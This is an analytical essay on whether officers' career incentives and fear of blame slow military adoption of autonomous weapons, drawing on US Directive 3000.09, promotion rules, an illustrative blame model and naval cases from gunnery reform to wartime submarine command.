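# Career incentives and blame as brakes on military adoption of autonomous systems

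## How armed forces reward, punish and adopt new systems

Armed forces hold individuals responsible for what happens under their command. An officer whose ship collides with another, whose unit kills the wrong people or whose equipment goes missing may stand trial, lose a post, pay for the loss or stop being promoted. Many of these forces now want officers to use machines that navigate, choose targets or attack without a person steering them, and any such machine will sometimes fail. One common explanation for the slow military adoption of autonomous systems is that an officer may refuse a machine that would serve the force well, because its failures would count against him or her personally in a way that the older method's failures would not.

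The explanation that career incentives and blame slow the adoption of autonomous systems is plausible but hard to test. Officers rarely record that they rejected a system to protect their careers, and a force may adopt slowly for other reasons. Testing the explanation requires defining autonomy, identifying who makes which decisions as a system moves from the laboratory to the battlefield, and establishing how a failure affects the officers involved. The United States publishes more of its rules on these matters than most countries do, so it is the main example here.

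### Autonomy and remote control

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without further human input. The task may be as simple as holding a course or as serious as choosing what to attack. A remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard, but a person steers it from a distance, so being uncrewed does not make it autonomous. For example, a soldier who flies a small drone into a trench by watching its video feed finds the target, chooses it and aims the drone.

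The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by the operator's part in choosing targets, however simple or advanced the technology. An autonomous weapon system can, after activation, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a missile that homes in on a selected formation is semi-autonomous, while a weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous. The department also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense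 Primer* (2026), semi-autonomous weapons are popularly described as having a human "in the loop", supervised ones a human "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones a human "out of the loop".

Some of these weapons are old. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes the US Navy's Phalanx, which detects and shoots at missiles that come too close to a warship, and Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. More than 30 countries were using defensive systems similar to the Phalanx, whose operators may have only a moment to accept or veto the machine's choice. Another of her examples, the X-47B drone, could take off and land by itself, but this doesn't show that it could attack autonomously. Dickinson also draws on the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who see autonomy as a continuum rather than the separate categories in official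 definitions. At one end, a machine alerts a person, who decides whether to fire. Further along, it fires unless a person vetoes. Further still, the human role is so small that the system is autonomous in practice, whatever its label.

Blame is assigned differently for autonomous weapons than for remotely controlled ones. When a remotely piloted drone hits the wrong house, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and why he or she fired. If an autonomous weapon hits it, nobody chose that house, so investigators must look instead at whoever switched the weapon on, authorised its use or originally approved it. Evidence about remotely piloted drones therefore applies only partly to autonomous weapons. It is more useful for understanding how armed forces respond to lost aircraft than how they respond to mistaken attacks.

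### Five stages and the people who decide

Adoption covers the development, purchase, fielding, authorisation and use of a new system. Fear of blame could slow any of these stages, though it would affect different officers at each one.

The services and defence agencies design and test the system. Under Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons also need approval from three officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer. They must verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will break off an engagement or request instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its users intended.

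Buying a system involves the officials who write requirements and contracts, and Congress, which votes the money. The services must also have lawyers review any weapon they intend to buy. Fielding a system, which means delivering it to the units that will use it, again requires three signatures, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. At this stage, instead of plans, the reviewers want tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system when it doesn't behave as intended.

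Combatant commanders (the four-star officers who run operations in a region or a field of warfare) and the commanders below them then authorise the weapon's use. They may use it only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. The unit commander and the operator are responsible for actual use, and their service must have certified the operator's training.

Many systems do not need the senior review. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, although Congress now requires notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so people far below the three officials decide whether to adopt a self-driving supply truck.

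The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, but no public replacement seems to have appeared by early December. According to the opening summary of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The passage that names commanders is narrower, keeping them accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy.

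Responsibility is more concentrated at the bottom of this structure than at the top. Three officials share an approval, supported by a working group of specialists, and some of them will have left office by the time a weapon fails in the field. The captain or battalion commander who used it is a single identifiable person who is still serving and hopes for promotion. If fear of blame slows adoption, it is most likely to do so at the authorisation and use stages.

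### How officers rise

American officers are promoted through promotion boards, panels of senior officers who compare the files of all eligible candidates and recommend some for promotion. RAND's *Promotion Boards* explains that the service secretaries convene the boards and set the criteria, the expected selection rates and the "zones", or bands of seniority, within which officers compete. For decades, boards considering candidates for general or admiral have looked at performance reports, command assignments, education and operational experience, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added a test of how colonels and Navy captains make decisions when they face a military problem under pressure.

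Under the "up-or-out" rule, an officer who is not promoted must usually leave. The law requires promotion boards to choose the best qualified officers from a group that is already strong, according to RAND's *Failure of Selection for Promotion*, so some capable officers fail every time. For ranks from first lieutenant to major, a second failure normally means discharge or retirement. Several sections of the U.S. Code provide for this, including the *Effect of failure of selection for promotion* section that covers first lieutenants. If Congress or a service cuts posts at a higher grade, promotions slow down, officers are less likely to be promoted and more of them have to leave, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*.

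A board choosing among nearly equal officers has to find some difference between them, and a single poor report is easy to spot. A small blemish can therefore hurt an officer's career far more than its seriousness would suggest. This is an inference from how the system works, not a measured effect, but it explains why an officer might worry about a failure that no court would examine.

In an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Jan Kallberg applies the same reasoning to innovation. The up-or-out model, which dates from the Defense Officer Personnel Management Act of 1980, obliges officers to keep showing success, but new projects begin with many failures. Officers also change posts after about two and a half years, which in Kallberg's view is too short to work through a project's setbacks and reach a result. The early failures therefore count against the officer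 who started the project, while a successor gets the credit for any eventual success. Kallberg offers no data on promotions. His main comparison is with the speed of medicine, particularly the COVID-19 vaccine, and it involves so many other differences that it only weakly supports the point about careers. The point about timing is stronger because it follows from the length of the posts alone.

### Four ways to answer for a failure

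Officers can be held personally accountable in four ways. Criminal law is the most severe and probably the least likely to be applied to an officer whose autonomous weapon goes wrong. Most war crimes require intent, as Dickinson explains, and when a machine has selected the target, there may be no one who intended what happened. Prosecutions under the law of war are rare in any case. Commanders have more reason to fear the military offences of negligence and dereliction of duty, which require a lower degree of fault.

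The second route is discipline and administrative action. Dickinson argues that this "administrative accountability", which covers inquiries, reprimands, removals and organisational reforms, suits autonomous weapons better than criminal law because it does not depend on proving intent. Its harshest measure for an officer is relief for cause, which is removal from a post because superiors have lost confidence in the officer.

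A Navy captain can be held responsible for a collision even when subordinates made the immediate mistakes and failed to call him. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy lawyer, describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*. The captain had gone to bed. Two officers on the bridge misidentified a merchant ship, decided not to change course, and understood the danger about a minute before the ships collided. Seven sailors died. Navy procedures required the officer in charge of the bridge to call the captain, but that officer did not. The Navy still relieved the captain and brought court-martial charges, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their substance.

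The *Fitzgerald* was under human control throughout, so the case shows only how the Navy handles errors by subordinates. Pyle then imagines that the captain had left an approved automatic steering system in charge and that it had made the same misidentification. In her view the captain should still answer for it, since a programmed machine is more predictable than a tired lieutenant. She concedes, however, that a captain trains and supervises the lieutenant but may have almost no control over the machine. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, and a captain can do little about any of them.

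The third route is financial liability, which usually concerns equipment. When a soldier's unit loses something valuable, the US military can open a property liability investigation, which may end in a deduction from the soldier's pay. Such investigations have covered lost drones.

The last route requires no formal finding or allegation of misconduct. An officer's career can stall because a superior writes a lukewarm report or a board prefers someone else. The officer may never learn the reason, and the effect does not appear in court records or disciplinary files.

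### Punishment for errors and the lack of reward

Armed forces discourage the adoption of new systems in two ways, which accounts of military caution often conflate. They punish errors made with a new system, which deters commanders from using one they already have. They also fail to reward specialising in the new system, which deters lieutenants years earlier, when they are choosing a field and can see that its experts do not become colonels. Those experts lack a promotion pathway, a sequence of posts through which specialists in a new way of fighting can reach senior rank. One of the main theories of military innovation is based on such pathways.

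Removing one brake would not necessarily remove the other. A force that forgave every honest failure might still have no senior officers who understood the machines. If it created a robotics branch with its own generals, a ship's captain outside that branch would still answer for a collision. The two brakes are easily conflated, as Kallberg's article shows. He identifies a fear of failed projects, which is the first brake, but recommends a separate career path for innovators, which mainly addresses the second.

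The Pentagon is working on career paths for robotics specialists. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memo from the team setting up a new four-star headquarters for uncrewed and autonomous forces. The memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields and ratings (enlisted sailors' occupations). This would let specialists build a career in robotics, but it would not change what happens to a commander whose machine fails.

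### A model of the officer's choice

Some arithmetic shows how punishment for errors could lead a sensible officer to refuse a better machine. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that an established method fails visibly in 10% of missions and an autonomous system in 6%. Suppose too that taking the full blame for a failure costs a career 100 units. When the established method fails, superiors put it down mostly to bad luck or the enemy, and the officer bears 20% of full blame. When the new system fails, they ask who decided to use it, and the officer bears 90%. The expected personal cost of each option is

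chance of visible failure × share of full blame × 100.

That comes to 2.0 for the established method and 5.4 for the autonomous system, so the officer refuses the autonomous system even though it fails less often. The officer would accept it only if it failed in fewer than about 2.2% of missions, which would make it four and a half times as reliable as the method it replaces.

| Situation | Established method | Autonomous system | Officer's choice |
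|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% × 20% × 100 = 2.0 | 6% × 90% × 100 = 5.4 | Refuses |
| War raises the established method's failure rate | 40% × 20% × 100 = 8.0 | 6% × 90% × 100 = 5.4 | Adopts |
| War raises both failure rates | 40% × 20% × 100 = 8.0 | 10% × 90% × 100 = 9.0 | Refuses |
| New doctrine lowers blame for the new system | 10% × 20% × 100 = 2.0 | 6% × 30% × 100 = 1.8 | Adopts |

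War can tip the choice toward the machine even if the rules about blame stay the same. The established method may become worse against a capable enemy, or it may always have been bad and only now fail where people can see it. But war can also make the machine less reliable. If jamming raises its failure rate from 6% to 10%, the officer goes back to refusing it, even though the established method now fails four times as often. In that row of the table, combat does not remove the problem.

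Doctrine can reduce the blame an officer bears. If the force declares that some losses of the new system are normal and that a commander who followed procedure will not answer for them, the officer's share of the blame might fall to 30%, making the machine slightly better for the officer than the established method. The force can also give more credit for success. In the starting case, the machine leaves the officer 3.4 units worse off than the established method and succeeds 94% of the time, so each success would have to bring more than about 3.6 units of extra credit to offset the difference.

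The result depends on the gap between the officer's 20% and 90% shares of blame. One reason to expect such a gap is that errors of commission (harm from acting) are easier to investigate than errors of omission (harm from failing to act). An officer who sends out a machine that kills the wrong people has made a decision that investigators can find and date. If the officer leaves the machine unused and the older method kills more people, there is usually nothing to investigate, because no one can identify the deaths that the machine would have prevented. Adoption would become safer for the officer if superiors treated the refusal as a decision in its own right and raised the officer's share of blame for the established method's failures above 54%.

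Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that it is morally wrong for a commander to knowingly pick a familiar but less discriminating process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI-enabled one is available, because the commander accepts avoidable harm for the sake of feeling safe. Official policy leans slightly the same way. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never engaging.

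The model's weakest point is its assumption that everybody knows the failure rates. A new weapon's true rate might be 6% or 26%, and an officer who fears blame has good reason to find out. Pyle counts the effect as a benefit, writing that responsibility will "deter the use of machines where the outcomes are uncertain". Filler partly agrees, since he thinks no commander may ethically use a system whose behaviour nobody can predict in the conditions at hand. Fear of blame may therefore be useful while a system is unproven and harmful once testing has established how reliable it is, although an officer's refusal looks the same from outside in both periods.

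### Evidence for the brake, and its rivals

Armed forces can be slow to adopt a system for many reasons, so slow adoption is not evidence that officers fear blame. Good evidence would be an officer who held back from using a working, available and authorised system, with some record that personal consequences were the reason. Better evidence would be a change in how much units used a system after the rules on blame changed, while the technology, budget and supply stayed much the same. It would also help to find differences in use between people who have the same machine but unequal exposure to punishment, or to run experiments that vary only the threat of blame. Statements that military culture is averse to risk are the most common evidence, but they are weaker. Evidence against the claim that fear of blame slows adoption would include units that still refused a system after the penalties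 were removed, or units that took one up eagerly while the penalties remained.

The main rival causes each have a sign by which to tell them apart.

- Immature technology. The machine works badly, or nobody has tested it enough to know. Officers who faced no penalty would refuse it too.
- Enemy countermeasures such as jamming and decoys. Use should then rise and fall with the enemy's methods, whatever the rules on blame.
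- Money. Units ask for the system and the budget does not provide it.
- Supply. The money is there, but factories cannot deliver enough machines, parts or batteries.
- Training and support. The machines arrive and sit in storage because no one can operate or repair them.
- Law and formal review. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sees long-standing friction between the pace of acquisition and the legal and ethical checks that go with the requirement for human judgment. Misunderstanding can have the same effect. Dickinson described the earlier version of the directive as a temporary ban on lethal, fully autonomous weapons, whereas the Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit them. An official who believes in a ban will hold back with no thought of a career.
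- Institutional interest. Communities built around ships, tanks or crewed aircraft defend their budgets and their standing. The motive belongs to the group, and it would survive a complete amnesty for individual mistakes.
- Conscience. Some officers think it wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, and would think so if no one could ever punish them.

These causes sometimes stem from career incentives or blame. A shortage of trained operators, for example, may result from a tight budget, or from ambitious people avoiding a field that does not lead to promotion. In the second case, an analyst who attributes the delay to training will underestimate the effect of career incentives.

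## Gunnery, carriers and submarines, 1898 to 1945, and the theories built on them

Scholars who study why armed forces adopt or reject new methods draw much of their evidence from before 1945. Three naval cases from that period help separate fear of punishment from lack of reward. In the first, officials in Washington rejected a better way of aiming guns. In the second, the US Navy gave its aviators a route to high command, which Britain's naval aviators lacked. In the third, submarine captains learned in peacetime that a superior might dismiss them if anyone saw their periscopes. People aimed the guns, flew the aircraft and chose the submarines' targets, so none of these cases involves an autonomous weapon in the modern sense. The closest thing to one is the submarines' torpedo, which kept its own depth after launch and set off its own charge.

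### Continuous-aim gunfire

The historian Elting Morison (1950) describes how naval gunners aimed from a rolling ship before 1898. The man aiming the gun, called the pointer, estimated the range, usually about 2,800 yards, and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the right angle. He then waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target, so he could fire only as often as the ship rolled. He also had to press the firing button just before the sights reached the target, to allow for his reaction time. Some guns had telescopic sights, but these were fixed directly to the barrel, and the recoil drove them into the eye of anyone who looked through them while firing.

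In 1898 the crews of the British warship HMS *Scylla* were shooting badly in rough weather, but their captain, Percy Scott, noticed that one gun pointer was doing better than the rest. Without realising it, the man was turning his wheel back and forth to follow the target as the ship rolled. Scott changed the gears so that every pointer could do this easily. He mounted the telescope on a sleeve so that the barrel recoiled through it, and rigged a small moving target at the muzzle for daily practice with a light rifle fixed in the gun. A pointer could now hold his aim through the whole roll and fire whenever he was ready, a method called continuous-aim firing.

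Morison estimated that British and American gunnery accuracy improved by about 3,000% in six years. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice in total. Six years later a single gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target fifteen times in one minute at the same range. The two shoots are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the method worked.

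William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports full of results. At first the Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of the Navy's gunnery equipment, and the Bureau of Navigation filed them without replying. Cockroaches ate parts of some. Sims then made his language deliberately shocking and sent copies to other officers in the fleet, which forced Washington to reply.

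The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance argued that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie with the men, whom the ships' officers were responsible for training. He also said continuous-aim firing was impossible, although Scott's ships and some American ones were already doing it. He cited tests in which five men had been unable to move a six-inch gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. The bureau had run those tests on dry land at the Washington Navy Yard. At sea the barrel's inertia helps the pointer, because the gun tends to stay where it is while the ship moves around it.

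Officials next attacked Sims personally, calling him an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. Sims held that post for the remaining six years of Roosevelt's presidency.

Morison gives several reasons for the resistance. Sims was an obscure officer 8,000 miles away, criticising gear that the officials reading his reports had designed. The Navy had also just won the Spanish-American War with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Morison's main explanation is that a navy is a society built around its weapons, and its members sense that a new weapon will rearrange it. The officials were right to expect this. Gunnery officers had counted for little before the reform, but after 1903 they became some of the most powerful people aboard, and promotion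 lists soon reflected the change.

Morison does not list fear of punishment among his reasons, and he mentions no official who expected to suffer for approving a method that might fail. But the bureau's claim that the equipment was sound did shift blame for bad shooting from its own designers to officers at sea. An office that both supplies a machine and judges its failures has a motive to find fault with the users.

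Sims took a larger career risk than the officials did, but he had protectors. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Rear Admiral George Remey, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, made sure that Sims's papers reached the Navy Department in 1901. Bradley Fiske, the inventor of the telescopic sight, had less support. Morison writes that Fiske put one on a ship in 1892 and even sketched the idea of continuous aim, but his captain condemned the sight as useless and Fiske turned to designing a range finder.

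### Careers in carrier aviation

An ambitious US naval officer in the 1920s had reason to avoid flying, because battleship officers ran the Navy and nobody yet knew what aircraft carriers would achieve in war. Admiral William Moffett, who headed the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921, set out to make aviation a path to high rank. His work is a central example in the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991).

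A lieutenant who learned to fly in 1922 would not be an admiral for decades, so Moffett's pathway had to give aviation senior supporters sooner. The Navy let established officers qualify as aviation observers by taking a shorter course than pilots did. In 1926 Congress reserved the command of carriers for officers who had qualified as aviators or observers. A battleship captain who wanted a carrier now had to learn something about flying, and a young pilot could see that his training would help him get command of an important group of ships. Because promotion boards prize command at sea, the law meant that aviation, previously a detour in an officer's career, could now help him get promoted.

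The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier with HMS *Furious*, as an article in Inkstick notes. But in 1918 the government put naval aircraft and their crews under the new Royal Air Force, and the Admiralty did not regain full control of them until 1939. For most of the period between the wars, the air force therefore shaped many of the crews' careers. Rosen treats British carrier aviation as a failed innovation. It had supporters but no durable promotion structure inside the navy.

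The comparison between the two countries supports Rosen's argument but cannot prove it, because the navies differed in more than their career rules. America's commitments in the Pacific gave its navy a strong reason to want aircraft that could travel with the fleet, and its officers explored this in war games throughout the 1920s. Britain faced different enemies in different seas, and its air force had its own views on how aircraft should be used.

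Moffett's scheme also left the penalties for error unchanged. A carrier captain who ran his ship aground was held responsible just as a battleship captain was. The case is therefore good evidence that rewards affect who joins a new field, but it offers little evidence about whether fear of error stops officers from using what they already have. The American services faced the same career problem again with drone pilots, and the Pentagon's plans for robotics specialists in the Autonomous Warfare Command resemble Moffett's solution.

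### Submarine captains and their torpedoes

The US Navy between the wars tolerated failure in some settings, such as its annual fleet exercises. *The American Wolf Packs* (Hoffman, 2016) describes how two sides fought without a script, umpires judged the results, and junior and senior officers openly criticised each other's moves afterwards. Failures in these exercises did little harm, and the Navy learned from them.

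For submarine captains, by contrast, avoiding detection became the first concern, because exercises in which aircraft took a large part had convinced the fleet that aircraft could find submarines easily. Shortly before the war, the commander of the Asiatic Squadron threatened to relieve captains if anyone even sighted their periscopes in an exercise or drill. Captains came to rely on attacking from underwater by sound alone, a method of doubtful value with the equipment of the time. They did not practise surface attacks at night, which German submarines were already using successfully, because the Navy considered night operations unsafe. Hoffman quotes another naval historian, who called the result "a pandemic of excessive cautiousness".

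Submarine captains were penalized only for errors of commission. Anyone on a surface ship could spot and report a periscope, but in peacetime nobody could count the enemy ships that a bolder captain would have sunk.

Caution had other sources besides fear of dismissal. The officer who took command of the Pacific submarines in January 1941 later wrote in a U.S. Naval Institute article that peacetime training had been inadequate mainly because of the safety precautions that the high command thought necessary. The Navy also planned to use submarines as scouts for the battle fleet, so nobody trained the crews to hunt merchant ships. Another U.S. Naval Institute article credits the exercises with showing that submarines should operate independently, which the Navy then wrote into its doctrine. The threat over periscopes is still unusually direct evidence because it specified both the outcome and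 the punishment, but no one has measured how many captains changed their behaviour because of it.

When war came, the submarines did less than expected. Hoffman reports that in all of 1942 they sank 180 ships totalling 725,000 tons, about as much tonnage as German submarines sank in two months in the North Atlantic. The Navy began removing captains. Clay Blair's history *Silent Victory* (1975), the source of the usual figure, states that the three submarine commands relieved about 40 of 135 captains in 1942, "almost 30 percent", mostly for a lack of results and otherwise for ill health or battle fatigue. Later accounts often round this up to a third and attribute the removals to the captains' timidity.

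In *The First Skipper Problem*, an article submitted in January 2018, Junge checked Blair's figure against patrol and assignment records and could confirm only 29 reliefs among 131 captains, or 22%. He breaks them down as follows.

| Reason for relief | Captains | Share of all 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor patrols | 14 | 11% |
| Physical or mental health | 10 | 8% |
| Bad planning or bad luck | 3 | 2% |
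| Unrecorded | 2 | 2% |

The Navy removed roughly one captain in nine for poor patrols, and that group includes more than cases of "lack of aggression", because a captain could attack boldly and still sink nothing. Removal usually did not end a captain's career, although Blair had implied that it did. Five of the 14 removed captains later commanded submarines again, and four received the Navy Cross, the second-highest award for valour, for actions on the same patrols that had counted as unproductive. Over the whole war, Junge identifies 60 of more than 700 captains as relieved of command. Twenty-five of the 60 commanded again, and only two left the service, both because of severe mental illness.

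The Navy also forgave some conspicuous mistakes. In 1942 Francis Brown ran the submarine S-39 aground so badly that the crew had to abandon it. Some officers recommended a court-martial, but the Navy gave him another submarine. John Crowley grounded USS *Flier* in 1944 and kept his command. Other captains lost their commands after a grounding, although one had a new submarine within weeks.

The Navy had not rewritten its rules on a captain's accountability, but the war changed which failing superiors punished. Before the war they threatened to relieve captains for cause if they exposed their submarines, and in 1942 they used the same power against captains who came home without results. The war also put different people in command.

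Rosen and Junge disagree about how much replacing submarine captains achieved. In Rosen's account, it was the main mechanism of wartime change. Submarines operated too far apart for headquarters to supervise their tactics, so it replaced the captains instead. The younger men who took over sank a disproportionate share of the ships. Junge argues that most of the early captains were probably doing what the Navy had trained them to do, and that relieving 29 or 40 of them "did little to change the odds". He points out that only five of 114 Atlantic patrols sank any ships, yet there is no record of a captain there losing command for lack of results.

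The submarine USS *Wahoo* offers the clearest comparison between captains. The Navy relieved Marvin Kennedy for not being aggressive enough, and his successor, Dudley Morton, sank enough ships in four patrols to rank third in the post-war tallies. That the same submarine did better under a new captain favours Rosen. But *Wahoo* is famous because the change worked, and Morton himself had recently lost command of another submarine, USS *Dolphin*, after his superior said it was filthy and Morton was not competent to fix it. He got a second chance because a senior officer knew him, largely from Naval Academy football.

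Superiors also judged captains by the results of a defective weapon. During the first full year of the war, according to HistoryNet, captains reported an alarming number of torpedoes that exploded early, failed to explode or missed for no obvious reason. The Bureau of Ordnance tested the depth control of the torpedo, the Mark 14, only after commanders in the field had repeatedly asked it to. Hoffman dates the problems to the first 18 months of the Pacific war, up to the middle of 1943. Peacetime practice had not exposed the faults, as Powers notes, and a generation of submariners had never heard a live torpedo explode.

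In the standard account, the bureau at first blamed captains and crews for poor aim and bad maintenance. The same bureau had blamed ships' officers for bad gunnery four decades earlier. From headquarters, a miss caused by a torpedo running too deep looked much like one caused by the captain's error. Nobody can now say how many of the 14 captains relieved for poor patrols would have kept their commands with working torpedoes. An officer who relies on an autonomous system faces a similar danger, because superiors may find it hard to tell a fault in the machine from a fault in its use.

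Even in the middle of the war, the Navy was slow to adopt new tactics. On 1 April 1943 Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, called for submarines to hunt in coordinated groups, as the Germans did. The first group set out on its combat patrol six months later. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, was reluctant, and his captains preferred to hunt alone. Hoffman attributes this partly to the fear of sinking a friendly submarine and partly to a culture that rewarded independent action. Technology had also been an obstacle. The Navy had tried similar tactics in 1941 but gave them up because submarines could not communicate well enough, a problem that better radar and radio had eased by 1943. Lockwood came to accept the idea, and 65 such groups had sailed from Hawaii by the end of the war.

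### Who makes an armed force change?

Roosevelt, Moffett and the younger submarine captains each suggest a different answer to that question, and scholars have built rival theories on such cases. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, traces the field to Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen argued that armed forces left to themselves favour methods that suit their organisation, and that change comes when defeat, or the fear of it, leads civilian leaders to intervene, usually with the help of military "mavericks" who know the service from inside. His best-known example is British air defence, where he credits civilians with pushing the Royal Air Force towards fighters in the late 1930s.

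Sims and Roosevelt fit this theory almost perfectly. Rosen objects that civilians can speed up a change but seldom create a lasting one, because they do not control who gets promoted. He argues that the Royal Air Force had already built much of its warning and command system before civilians stepped in. He also notes that when President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, it complied formally but changed little. *Deviance and Innovation* (Drake and McClain, 2024) gives a more recent example. Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced the services to buy heavily armoured trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan, but after he left they returned to their earlier priorities, possibly for good reasons.

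Rosen's theory treats peace and war separately. In peacetime, respected senior officers notice a large change in the world and work out a new idea of how to win. They turn it into new tasks and create a promotion pathway for the people who perform them. His examples include carriers, the Marine Corps' preparation for amphibious landings, and the Army's move to helicopters. Wartime innovation is harder because a force must decide what success means, gather the information to measure it, and then act before the war ends. In the submarine campaign, for example, new captains changed tactics fairly quickly, but the Navy was slow to grasp how merchant ship losses were affecting Japan's economy.

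Drake and McClain doubt that senior officers have as much power as Rosen claims. For example, the Marine Corps adopted a manual called *Warfighting* in 1989. Marines use its vocabulary, but Drake and McClain see wide agreement that its ideas remain largely an aspiration more than 30 years later.

A third group of scholars explains military innovation by rivalry between the services, which compete for missions and money. One of their standard examples is the US Army's "Pentomic" division of the 1950s, a reorganisation for nuclear war when the Army was losing the competition for funding. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the reorganisation, admitted in his memoir that he had made up "Pentomic" as an advertising man's adjective. The example also shows a weakness in the explanation, since a service can compete by changing its image more than its methods.

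Scholars of military culture, the fourth group, study the habits and beliefs that officers share. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff argued that culture changes when senior leaders reshape it, when an outside shock forces it to change or when a military copies foreign professionals. Of the four approaches, this one leaves the most room for blame as an explanation. An article from CIMSEC, a maritime security group, quotes the historian J.N. Westwood on the Russian navy that lost to Japan in 1904 and 1905, whose officers came from a society where "avoidance of blame was more important than technical competence or imaginative enterprise". But Westwood was explaining how those officers fought, not why they refused new equipment. Cultural explanations can also become circular if the only evidence for a cautious culture is that people behaved cautiously.

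### Change from below, capacity and harmful innovation

In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed these four schools and observed that all of them explained change as starting at the top. He called for more research on changes that begin in fighting units. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, German gunners turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft guns on tanks, even though a German army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) gives a modern example. In 2021 the intelligence section of an American infantry division thought of tethering commercial drones to fighting vehicles so that scouts could see further ahead, and the Army is now turning this into an official programme. Greco does not describe the drones as autonomous weapons.

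Grissom's critics question whether such changes last. Griffin reports that Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, found that good improvisation by units may reduce the pressure on the army as a whole to learn. An article in the Small Wars Journal argues that lasting change in the US Army has to come from senior leaders, who must oversee any change that requires them to accept risk.

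In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz asks why a new way of fighting spreads to some countries and not others. He argues that it depends on adoption capacity, a force's ability to meet the financial and organisational demands of an innovation. A cheap innovation can still spread slowly if armed forces must reorganise to use it, and Horowitz expects forces that experiment and define their purpose broadly to manage this better. His cases include battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers spread to few navies because they were expensive and required difficult organisational changes.

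Most of these theories assume that adopting the new method would be good. Kuo (2021) disputes this in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, an early version of an argument he published in 2022. He compares British and German tank forces before the Second World War. Both armies innovated. The Germans combined tanks with infantry and artillery, while the British built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with hardly any support. The British brigades did badly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942.

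Kuo blames a mismatch between commitments and resources. When a service's duties grow while its budget shrinks, it is tempted to gamble on a new capability and pay for it by cutting old ones, before it has good reason to believe the new one works. In war it discovers that the new capability cannot do the job alone and that the enemy can exploit the loss of the old ones. An article in the Army War College's War Room cites his work as a warning against valuing novelty for its own sake. Posen made a similar point in 1984, when he suggested calling a lack of innovation "stability" instead of "stagnation".

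None of these scholars set out to explain fear of blame. The right-hand column of the table is therefore an inference from each theory.

| Theory | Where change begins | Implication for an officer who fears blame |
|---|---|---|
| Posen | Civilian leaders who fear defeat | A civilian leader who orders adoption can protect those who obey, but perhaps only while in office |
| Service rivalry | Competition for budgets and missions | The service loses by lagging behind, but the individual commander may not, so the fear remains |
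| Rosen | Senior officers who create a promotion pathway | Specialists gain a reason to join, while the penalties for error stay the same |
| Culture | Leaders, shocks and foreign models | New rules will achieve little while officers still expect punishment |
| Grissom | Units in the field | New methods spread where commanders tolerate unofficial experiments |
| Horowitz | Money and the ability to reorganise | A rich force with good machines can still lag if it punishes experiments |
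| Kuo | A service with too many duties and too little money | Some hesitation is useful, and removing every penalty could speed up a bad gamble |

### Innovation as deviance

Drake and McClain, both serving lieutenant colonels when they wrote, think the existing theories overlook a point they have in common, which is that people who believe in the established way of doing things see any innovation as a form of deviance. They take the idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1938 that some social structures push certain people towards breaking the rules, and listed innovation as one way of doing so. Armed forces have what psychologists call a "tight" culture, with many strict norms, so their members react to a new idea roughly as a body does to an infection.

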